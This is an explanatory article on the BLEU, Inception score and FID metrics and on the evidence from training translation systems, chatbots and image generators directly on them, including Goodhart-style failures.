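# What happens when BLEU, the Inception score and FID are optimised directly

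## What BLEU, the Inception score and FID measure

BLEU, the Inception score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) are formulas that grade the output of generative systems without a human judge. BLEU (2002) grades machine translations, while IS (2016) and FID (2017) grade image generators. People want a faithful translation in good English, or a picture that could pass for a photograph. A person can easily recognise these qualities, but they are very hard to compute. The three formulas are called proxy metrics because they compute something simpler that tends to go along with what people want.

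Researchers have used these scores to grade finished systems, and also to choose between versions of a system, tune its settings and, in some cases, train it to improve the score directly. How well these other uses work depends a good deal on what the formulas take into account and leave out.

### BLEU

BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") compares a translation system's output with one or more human translations of the same text, called reference translations. Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu at IBM introduced it in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002).

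BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, it computes the precision $p_n$, the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference.

Plain precision does not penalise repetition. If the reference contains "the", an output of "the" repeated nine times gets full marks for single words. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which means that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If there are several references, the limit comes from the one in which the n-gram occurs most often. With a single reference that contains "the" twice, the nine repetitions score 2/9.

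Precision alone also favours short outputs, since a few safe words will nearly all match. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. With $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for the length of the reference,

$$\mathrm{BP} = 1 \text{ if } c > r, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = e^{\,1 - r/c} \text{ if } c \le r,$$

and the full score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

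The second factor is a geometric mean, so one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. A short sentence can easily have no four-word run in common with its reference. This is one reason people compute BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches from all the sentences before dividing. Scores lie between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

Take the reference "the committee will vote on the plan on Friday", and two possible outputs. "The committee will vote on Friday on the plan" is correct. "The committee will not vote on the plan on Friday" is false. The counts, ignoring capitals, are these:

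| | Correct output | False output |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 9 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word runs matched | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Three-word runs matched | 4 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Four-word runs matched | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The false sentence scores higher because moving "on Friday" forward breaks up more of the long runs of matching words than inserting "not" does. The choice of inserted word makes no difference to the score. Replacing "not" with "also" makes the sentence nearly right, but it still scores 0.66. Every run of words in the fragment "the committee will vote" appears in the reference, so the fragment would score 1 without the brevity penalty. With the penalty, it scores $e^{1-9/4}$, or about 0.29.

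This is a bit unfair, because BLEU works worst on a single sentence with one reference. Papineni and colleagues expected it to misjudge single sentences and relied on the errors averaging out over a test set. That is reasonable as long as the errors are not systematic. But a system tuned to the score might make the same score-raising error in every sentence, and averaging would not remove it.

Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of English translations of Chinese news stories, three from commercial programs and two from human translators. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 translated sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the five sets, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and at 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings. However, each correlation rests on only five points, and two of those are for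 human translators, whom any sensible metric should rank above the software of 2002. At the time, nobody had yet built a translation program to score well on BLEU.

The BLEU paper explicitly recommended that developers use the score during development. According to the paper, human evaluation took weeks, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. The paper also cautioned against comparing scores from tests with different numbers of references, because a translation scored against more references has more chances to match.

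### The Inception score

Image generators have no reference to compare with, since there is no single correct picture of a dog. In the mid-2010s the leading generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network, the generator, produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Each network's loss measures how well it does against the other, so the losses give no usable measure of image quality. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first tried paying annotators to judge the images. The results varied with the design of the task and the annotators' motivation, and they changed drastically when annotators got feedback on their mistakes, which made them much better at spotting flaws.

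Their automatic alternative borrows an existing network called Inception, an image classifier. Given a picture $x$, it returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for each of the 1,000 categories $y$ in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Salimans and colleagues reasoned that a picture of something recognisable should lead to a confident prediction, with most of the probability on a few categories. A varied set of pictures should also spread over many categories, so that the average prediction $p(y)$ is close to even. The score combines the two:

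$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over generated images. The score is high when the predictions for individual images differ strongly from the average prediction.

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the logarithm of the score is a familiar quantity, the mutual information between image and predicted class:

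$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = I(y; x) = H(y) - H(y|x).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the predicted class of a randomly chosen generated image, and $H(y|x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the classifier is given the image. The mutual information, $H(y) - H(y|x)$, is never negative, so the score is at least $e^0 = 1$. The entropy of 1,000 categories is at most $\ln 1000$, so the score is at most 1,000.

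Suppose a classifier with two categories predicts 0.9/0.1 for half of a generator's images and 0.1/0.9 for the other half. The average prediction is even, so $H(y) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Each single prediction has an entropy of about 0.325. The difference is 0.368, so the Inception score is $e^{0.368} \approx 1.44$. If the classifier were certain of every image, $H(y|x)$ would be zero and the score would be 2, the maximum for two categories.

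The Inception score does not compare generated images with real ones. Barratt and Sharma give an example with numbers in place of images. The true data come from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, and an ideal classifier gives the probability that a number came from each curve. These probabilities are nearly equal for numbers near zero and close to 0 or 1 for numbers far from it, so the best-scoring generator outputs plus infinity half the time and minus infinity the other half. The true distribution scores lower than this generator, and lower than an even spread of numbers from −100 to 100.

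The Inception score also doesn't reward variety within a category. A generator that could make exactly one image per ImageNet category would get the maximum score of 1,000 if the classifier recognised each image with certainty.

Real photographs score far below the maximum Inception score. Using one common version of the network, Barratt and Sharma measured about 63.7 for ImageNet's validation photographs and about 9.7 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Images can therefore score much higher than real photographs, but the excess does not reflect greater realism. Barratt and Sharma also found that the score depends on the implementation of the classifier. Two implementations of Inception-v3 with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (77.2% and 77.7%) gave the same CIFAR-10 pictures scores of 9.7 and 10.9, a difference large enough to account for many claimed advances.

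The evidence that the Inception score agrees with human judgement comes from CIFAR-10. Salimans and colleagues showed annotators an equal mix of real images and images from their best model, and the annotators classified 78.7% correctly. When the generated images were limited to the top 1% by Inception score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, about a quarter of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. Real images also scored higher than every model compared, and models that had partly collapsed and produced repetitive images scored low. The researchers reported that the score matched their own impression of quality, though they could tell real images from generated ones more than 95% of the time.

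CIFAR-10 is an odd dataset for validating the Inception score, because its images do not fit the classifier's categories. Barratt and Sharma list "milk can" and "fox squirrel" among the ten most frequent predictions for a dataset of things like cars, cats and ships. The classifier is also rather unsure about these images. The average entropy of its predictions was 4.7 bits, compared with 6.5 bits for random noise and 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs. The score did agree with the annotators, but confident recognition only partly explains why.

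Salimans and colleagues called their Inception score a "rough guide" for models trained by some independent criterion. They warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, images that a classifier labels confidently but that don't look like the predicted object to a person. They had some relevant experience, having tried a closely related training objective with less success.

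### FID

Unlike the Inception score, FID compares generated images with real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about training, which proposed separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator. Each image again goes through the Inception network, but the calculation stops just before the class probabilities, at a layer that represents the image as 2,048 numbers. Those numbers are the image's feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is a feature space. The real images form one cloud of points in this space and the generated images form another.

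FID compares the two clouds by their means and covariances, which is to say by where each cloud is centred, how widely it spreads in each direction, and how its features vary together. Write $m$ and $C$ for the mean and covariance of the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for those of the real ones. Then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) with those means and covariances. Lower is better.

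With a single feature in place of 2,048, the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations:

$$(\mu - \mu_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2.$$

If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this feature, a generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 is at a distance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A generator that repeats a single image with a feature value of 0 has the right mean but no spread, so its distance is 1. FID therefore detects a loss of variety even within a single category, which the Inception score would not.

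However, a distance of zero does not mean that the two distributions are the same. For example, a source that outputs only −1 and +1, each half the time, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard normal distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance between them is zero, even though one is a smooth bell curve and the other produces only two values. Heusel and colleagues note that two distributions are equal only if they agree on a complete family of statistics, and say they kept only the first two, mean and covariance, for practical reasons. They assumed that the features follow a normal distribution because this adds the fewest assumptions once the mean and covariance are fixed.

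FID also does not measure whether the images are new. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) compared a GAN with a "model" that outputs its training images. The training images scored better on both metrics. Their FID against held-out test images was 5.63, compared with 38.6 for the GAN (lower is better), and their Inception score was 11.3, compared with 6.49 (higher is better). Neither formula rules out plain copying, though researchers can agree to disallow it.

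FID also requires many images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a sample of fewer than 2,048 images cannot give it full rank, which is why people usually generate 50,000. *The Role of ImageNet Classes* (2022) lists the sample count, the exact copy of the feature network and low-level image processing among the factors that noticeably change FID. It also points out that FID combines realism and variety in one figure, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other and leave the score unchanged.

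The original evidence that FID agrees with human judgement did not include any human ratings. Heusel and colleagues took CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and damaged it in six ways: they added random noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl, or stray black and white pixels, or replaced some faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage, while the Inception score wavered, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved the wrong way. They described FID's behaviour as consistent with human judgement, on the fair assumption that people like a picture less the more noise it contains. But this damage is much cruder than the differences between two good generators. The paper also gives no warning like the one that came with the Inception score.

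Later comparisons gave FID some support, and *The Role of ImageNet Classes* cites several studies for the view that it tracks human judgements of realism reasonably well. But FID does not rise steadily with every kind of damage to the images. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana (2024) added noise to the compressed code from which another network rebuilds a picture, which changed the picture more subtly than adding noise to the pixels. FID fell over the first few levels of distortion, which would mean that the images were improving.

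### The FD ratio

It is hard to tell from an FID alone whether 3.3 is good. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, make the scale easier to read by using real photographs as the unit. ImageNet has a training set and a separate validation set. The validation photographs are as real as photographs get, and still their FID against the training set is 1.68, since two finite collections never have quite the same statistics. The FD ratio, or FDr, divides by that figure:

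$$\mathrm{FDr} = \frac{\mathrm{FD}(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}.$$

FD is the Fréchet distance in any chosen feature space, and FID is FD computed with Inception-v3 features. Validation images have a ratio of exactly 1 by definition, and a set of images with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the training set as the validation images are.

Raw distances in different feature spaces differ by orders of magnitude, so they can't be compared without a unit of this kind. Yang and colleagues compute the ratio with six networks and call the plain average FDr6. One generator they examined, pMF-B, had an FID of 3.31 before any further training. Its ratios were 1.98 with Inception-v3 and 1.93 with ConvNeXt-v2, both convolutional networks. The other four networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate them to one another.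 They gave far worse ratios of 10.13 (DINOv2), 13.81 (MAE), 23.30 (CLIP) and 31.03 (SigLIP2). The average of all six is 13.70. CLIP and SigLIP2, the two networks trained to match pictures with text, make up two thirds of that average, so the six networks don't contribute equally to FDr6.

Yang and colleagues wanted a measure besides FID because by 2026 many published generators had an FID around or below 1.5, better than that of the validation photographs, while people could still tell the generated images from real ones. They do not present FDr6 as a substitute for human evaluation. Its value depends on which networks are used to compute it, and it compares only means and covariances, so it would also fail to detect the source that outputs only −1 and +1.

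### How a score becomes an objective

The early comparisons with human judgement all used systems that had been built without optimising the metrics. Gulrajani and colleagues distinguish between using a metric to evaluate existing models chosen independently of it and developing models with the metric in mind. Agreement with human judges in the first case does not by itself show that a metric will still agree with them when models are optimised for it.

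People can optimise for a score gently or hard, and the usual term for how hard they push a system towards a high score is optimisation pressure. From the weakest to the strongest, the main ways are roughly these:

1. Choosing among finished models. Training leaves behind a series of checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different moments, and a team keeps the one with the best score. Heusel and colleagues did this in the very paper that introduced FID: they set learning rates as high as they could while FID (or, for text, another distance) still fell, and stopped training where it no longer did. Barratt and Sharma report that researchers commonly used the Inception score to decide when to stop training, which settings to use and even which architecture. They add a slower version of the same thing, in which a whole field selects for a score by promoting the models that do well on it.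 They expected this to matter only if it went on for a long time. Yang and colleagues, writing eight years later, describe the field's work on FID as nearly a decade of collective "gradient descent".

2. Filtering data. A team scores possible training examples, throws out the low scorers and trains on the rest. The score now affects what the system learns, though only by way of examples that already existed.

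3. Choosing among sampled outputs. The system produces many candidates and the score decides which one the user gets. The test in which Salimans and colleagues kept the top 1% of images was a case of this. In translation the best-known form is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which samples many translations of a sentence and picks the one that a metric rates closest to all the others. The choice happens afresh for every sentence, but it can never return anything that the system would not have produced anyway.

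4. Training on the score. An algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, step after step, in whichever direction raises the score. For the image metrics this can work through gradients, because every part of the calculation is differentiable. BLEU counts whole words and has no gradient, so training has to go through samples: the system produces several translations, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Minimum risk training (MRT) is the standard method of this kind. A milder variant mixes the metric with an ordinary objective, as *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) does by adding an evaluation metric as a second target beside the usual GAN loss.

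Bits give a rough measure of how strongly selection optimises a metric. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints is a single choice worth about 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20). Picking the best of 100 outputs is worth about 6.6 bits, and that choice is repeated for every output returned. Training isn't limited to a fixed pool of candidates, so with enough steps it can reach outputs that the original system would almost never have produced. This order is only approximate, because a few small training steps may optimise the metric less strongly than picking the best of ten thousand samples.

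Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into several types of failure and argues that its importance depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the measure.

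## The case for tuning translation systems to BLEU

There is a good argument for training a translation system on BLEU, even though Goodhart's law is a warning against training on a metric. The system has to learn from something a computer can calculate, which will always be a proxy for good translation. If BLEU is the best measure available, training on anything else means optimising a worse proxy and hoping that BLEU improves along with it.

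The usual alternative is likelihood training, which adjusts a neural translation system to give a high probability to each word of the reference translation, given the reference words before it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, point out two mismatches between this training and the way the system is used and evaluated. During training the system always continues a correct sentence, but in use it produces a translation one word at a time and has to continue its own output, mistakes included. The training loss also measures errors word by word, while BLEU scores whole translations.

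For the earlier reference, "the committee will vote on the plan on Friday", likelihood training counts only "the" as correct after "the committee will vote on". It penalises a system that gives "Friday" a higher probability at this point, even though the system may be producing "the committee will vote on Friday on the plan", a correct translation with a BLEU of 0.64.

### Minimum error rate training

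Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed tuning a system directly on the metric. The statistical systems of the time pieced translations together from short phrases and ranked the candidates by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{m} \lambda_m\, h_m(e, f).$$

Here $f$ is the source sentence and $e$ is a candidate translation. Each $h_m$ is a feature, such as how often the chosen phrases translate each other in existing texts, a language model's score for the fluency of the English, or the length of the output. Minimum error rate training (MERT) sets the weights $\lambda_m$.

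Tuning to BLEU changes only the system's weights. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, explain that developers first extracted phrases from up to tens of millions of translated sentences, without considering the metric, and then tuned the weights on about a thousand others. The tuning sentences had to be separate because the system already stored long phrases from the first set, and tuning on the same sentences would have produced weights that relied on those phrases.

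Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. Translate the tuning sentences with the current weights and keep a list of the best candidates for each.
2. Choose a direction in which to change the weights, for example by raising just one of them. Each candidate's score then changes at a constant rate, so its graph is a straight line, and the system outputs whichever candidate has the highest line.
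3. Find every point at which the highest line changes. Between two such points the output stays the same, and so does the metric. Calculate the metric for each interval over all the sentences and move the weights to the best interval.
4. Translate again with the new weights, add any new candidates to the lists, and repeat until there are no new candidates and no better weights.

Suppose a sentence has three candidate translations, with translation scores of −1, −2 and −5 and language-model scores of −4, −2 and −1. The only free weight, $\gamma$, multiplies the language-model score, so the totals are $-1-4\gamma$, $-2-2\gamma$ and $-5-\gamma$. The system picks the first candidate, which has 4 errors, when $\gamma$ is below 0.5; the second, which has 1 error, when $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 3; and the third, which has 3 errors, when $\gamma$ is above 3. For a second sentence, it switches from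 a translation with 3 errors to one with 1 error as $\gamma$ rises past 2.

| Weight $\gamma$ | Errors in sentence 1 | Errors in sentence 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The search picks a weight between 2 and 3, which is the exact optimum along the line. The search doesn't need a gradient, which BLEU lacks. To tune to BLEU, the algorithm adds up n-gram matches and lengths instead of errors, then computes the score from the totals.

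The candidate lists contain only a tiny part of what the system could produce, so the procedure retranslates repeatedly. Macherey and colleagues extended the search from lists to a compact graph, which holds several orders of magnitude more candidates, and got moderate further gains in BLEU. According to Neubig and Watanabe, virtually all modern statistical systems included an optimisation step of this kind by 2016.

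### Which metric to tune to

Och expected that better metrics would lead directly to better translations. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested this by tuning the same systems to many different metrics, scoring each result on the others, and asking people which translations they preferred. Besides BLEU, the metrics included translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and METEOR, which matches single words and also accepts synonyms. These are some of the results for Chinese to English:

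| Tuned to | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Tuning to a metric generally gave the best results on metrics of the same family. For example, a system tuned to a version of BLEU that counts matches of up to three words scored 32.5 on standard BLEU, higher than the system tuned to standard BLEU. The BLEU-tuned system also scored reasonably well on the other metrics, but the METEOR-tuned system did very badly on TER.

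In the human test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared translations of 200 sentences per language. For Chinese, they preferred tuning to BLEU over tuning to TERp, a refined version of TER, in 57.5% of cases (p = 0.02). For Arabic, they preferred tuning to BLEU over tuning to a version of METEOR in 62% of cases (p < 0.001). Most of the other pairs showed no clear preference. With 25 comparisons reported, a single p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence, but the Arabic result is stronger.

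The result for TERp is surprising because earlier studies had found that TER and TERp agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. A metric can therefore be better for grading finished systems and still be no better, or even worse, as a tuning target. Cer and colleagues suspected that their systems lacked the features to make use of TER's more lenient treatment of word order. They concluded that BLEU and its close relative NIST were still the best choices for tuning. They did not test a system trained on likelihood alone, so the study supports choosing BLEU over its rivals but gives little evidence on whether tuning beats not tuning.

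### Minimum risk training

That comparison came with neural systems, which have no short list of weights for MERT to search. Shen and colleagues instead trained the whole network on the metric with minimum risk training (MRT). The risk is the average loss over the translations that the system might produce, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{s} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta)\, \Delta(y, y^{(s)}).$$

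Here $x^{(s)}$ is a source sentence, $y^{(s)}$ its reference translation, $y$ a possible output and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The loss $\Delta$ is usually the negative of a sentence-level BLEU, smoothed so that a sentence without a matching four-word run doesn't automatically score zero. The metric doesn't have to be differentiable, because training changes only the probabilities $P$.

Shen and colleagues give an example with three possible translations, whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. The first is the best. Four versions of a model might spread their probability like this:

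| | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Translation 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Translation 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

The risk falls as probability moves to the best translation. If the three probabilities come from a softmax, the usual last step of such a network, the slope of the risk with respect to the input for translation $i$ is $P_i(\Delta_i - \mathcal{R})$. For model 1 this gives −0.10, +0.10 and 0. A small training step therefore raises the input for translation 1, lowers it for translation 2 and does not change it for translation 3, whose loss equals the average. MRT thus favours translations that are better than the average of those the system might have produced.

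It is infeasible to sum over every possible translation, so Shen and colleagues sampled 100 translations of each sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference. They also raised each probability to the power 0.005 before rescaling, which nearly evens them out. A candidate ten billion times as probable as another gets only about 1.12 times the weight. BLEU fell dramatically when they used a power of 0.1 instead.

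MRT raised the BLEU score of a likelihood-trained network by up to 7.2 points on Chinese to English, from 33.7 to 40.9 on one test set. The gains were much smaller for English to French (29.9 to 31.3) and English to German (16.5 to 18.0). TER also improved on every Chinese test set, by up to 8.3 points, although it was not the training objective. That is some reassurance, but TER compares words with the same references as BLEU, so it could miss many of the same faults.

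As in the earlier experiments, BLEU was a good target even for other metrics. On the validation set, training on BLEU brought TER down to 53.5, while training on TER itself brought it down only to 53.8 and left BLEU slightly below that of the likelihood-trained model. Shen and colleagues suggest that TER was the weaker target because they calculated the loss on single sentences but evaluated the system on the whole set.

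They also had two people compare translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced which. One person preferred MRT in 54% of cases and likelihood training in 22%. The other preferred MRT in 53% and likelihood training in 25%. The sample is small, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. This comparison is the most direct evidence here that training on BLEU can improve translations in the judgment of human readers, though it covers one language pair and a fairly weak starting system. Google's side-by-side test of a stronger system in 2016 found no such gain.

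*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) makes the same argument from the mismatch and applies MRT with only 20 samples per sentence. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) treats translation as reinforcement learning, in which the network writes a whole sentence, receives its BLEU score as a reward, and becomes more or less likely to write such a sentence again. Its method, MIXER, combines this with ordinary likelihood training and samples one sentence at a time, whereas MRT compares many. Researchers later disputed how much such systems learn from the reward.

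### Why this did little visible harm

Developers routinely tuned translation systems to BLEU for years without getting nonsense, even though BLEU has faults that an optimiser could find. For example, the false sentence about the committee outscored a correct one.

Part of the explanation is that BLEU blocks the two easiest ways to inflate the score. Cer and colleagues note that without the brevity penalty, tuning would probably have produced absurdly short translations. Clipping likewise prevents a system from scoring well by endlessly repeating words.

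A larger part of the explanation, at least for MERT, is that the optimiser could change very little. Cer and colleagues tuned 14 weights for Chinese and 16 for Arabic, and all sentences in a language shared the same weights. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, each with a fixed list of 100 candidates. Choosing freely among them would take 6.6 bits per sentence, or about 6,600 bits in all. With 14 shared weights, the ranking of any two candidates for a sentence flips at one flat boundary in the space of weights. The roughly five million boundaries divide that space into at most about $2^{258}$ regions, so tuning can make at most about 258 bits' worth of choices, or about a quarter of a bit per sentence. That is enough to make all the translations a bit longer or more fluent, but far too little to find a separate trick for each one.

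A system with so few weights could still overfit a little. Cer and colleagues found that tuning to versions of BLEU that count longer runs of words produced more four-word matches on the tuning sentences than tuning to standard BLEU did, but not on new text.

The candidates were also mostly sensible, because they were built from phrases that human translators had used and were ranked partly by a language model that gives fluent English higher scores. A bad translation with a high BLEU score could do damage only if the system proposed it. Searching over arbitrary strings of words for the highest BLEU score would remove this protection.

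MRT can change every parameter in the network, so it lacks the protection of having few weights. Its candidates are still sensible, because it starts from a likelihood-trained model and samples from that model's own output. Every set of samples also includes the reference, which has the highest possible BLEU, so training keeps pulling the network towards a real human translation, much as likelihood training does. This protection depends on the network staying close to where it started, and would weaken if training went on long enough for the samples to become strange.

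### BLEU as a reward for chatbots

The case for training on BLEU has recently reappeared outside translation. Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model, a large network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with BLEU, scoring each chatbot answer against good reference answers to the same instruction.

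They first checked how often BLEU picks the same answer as a human user, on 889 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by other language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer gave 65.1%, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters gave 76.7%. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports two figures, 75.6% and 77.6%. BLEU needs good references. With a single reference from a very small language model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

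For training, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 instructions, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU. The model wrote eight answers to each, and the training algorithm (group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO) made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This is close in spirit to MRT. They trained other copies with the 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU, and others again by likelihood on the reference answers. Another language model then graded all of them on four benchmarks, with these averages:

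| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Likelihood training | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The second and third rows are a modern version of the old comparison, since both methods learn from the same reference answers. Training on BLEU did better than training on likelihood for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for Llama. Chang and colleagues caution that the two kinds of training are hard to compare fairly. They also tried random rewards on the Qwen models, which barely helped the larger one and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU seem to depend on the score itself.

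The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which method had produced which. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good as the reward-model answer in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so if the second annotator called as few as seven pairs a tie, that person preferred the reward-model answer more often than the BLEU-trained one. The results suggest rough parity, but the test was too small to rule out a modest difference and included no likelihood-trained answers.

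Models trained on BLEU did better than both alternatives in an automatic check of factual claims on two of three question sets, though the check tests whether the claims in an answer are true, not whether they answer the question. After training on BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller one 51.6%. The word occurs in fewer than 1% of the references, so BLEU is unlikely to have rewarded it. Chang and colleagues think the training algorithm amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models. The versions trained with reward models did something similar with "Sure!".

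Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms than earlier attempts had. But they also optimised quite gently, making one pass through 5,000 instructions, or about 1,250 small updates. They did not fully explore longer training, so their results don't show how much further one could raise BLEU before the answers got worse.

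## The case for training image generators on Fréchet distance

The argument for training on FID is much like the one for training on BLEU. People judge an image generator by the whole set of images it produces, including how varied they are, but most current generators learn from one image at a time. In a typical training step, the network receives a photograph with noise added and learns to predict the clean version. FID compares whole sets of images, so training on it removes this mismatch between training and evaluation.

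Unlike BLEU, FID is differentiable, so training can minimise it directly. The main obstacles were computation time and the number of images needed.

### A faster FID

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, addressed the time it takes to calculate FID. The slow part is the matrix square root $(CC_w)^{1/2}$, which took about 10 seconds on their machine, and a training run might need it 100,000 times.

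FID needs only the trace of this square root, which is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $CC_w$. For a batch of 128 generated images, the covariance is $C = AA^\top$, where $A$ has 2,048 rows and 128 columns. The large matrix $AA^\top C_w$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 128-by-128 matrix $A^\top C_w A$, so

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,(CC_w)^{1/2} = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i(A^\top C_w A)}.$$

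The result is exact. Using the small matrix cut the time for one FID calculation from about 12 seconds to 0.23, which saves about 13 days over 100,000 training steps.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj then added FID to the generator's usual loss in three GANs, scaling it to the same size as the loss from the discriminator. These are the averages over three runs of each:

| GAN | Dataset | FID, normal training | FID, with FID in the loss |
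|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | CIFAR-10 | 21.81 | 11.48 |
| DCGAN | CelebA | 15.67 | 11.03 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 129.48 | 97.64 |

They trained on the distance to the training images but measured these scores against validation images, so memorising the training set's statistics does not explain the gains. SNGAN even beat the published CIFAR-10 scores of two newer designs, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.73), although the best system of the time had reached 7.01.

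Training on FID should improve FID, so the more interesting question is whether it also improves the images. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took a trained BigGAN, discarded its discriminator, trained the generator on FID alone and tracked how 64 of its images changed. A headless dog gained ears, eyes or a head in every repetition of the experiment, and a bird without a beak gained something like a beak. The researchers picked out these two examples, and nobody rated the other images. But the examples do show that the gradient of FID can add a missing part of an animal, which is a larger change than altering a few pixels in a way that fools the Inception network.

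Some of the generated dogs had two heads, which Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suggest follows from the Fréchet distance formula. Suppose one of Inception's features responds to heads. If the generated dogs have too few heads on average, adding a head to any of them reduces the difference in means, even if that dog already has one.

The discriminator also mattered. Glow, a generator with no discriminator, produced unrealistic artifacts when they trained it on FID and its ordinary loss together. SNGAN did the same when they removed its discriminator after 1,000 steps. They suspected that a discriminator learns to detect such artifacts and penalises them. They concluded that using FID as a loss can improve images, but that it remained unclear when it does.

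### Statistics from many images, gradients from a few

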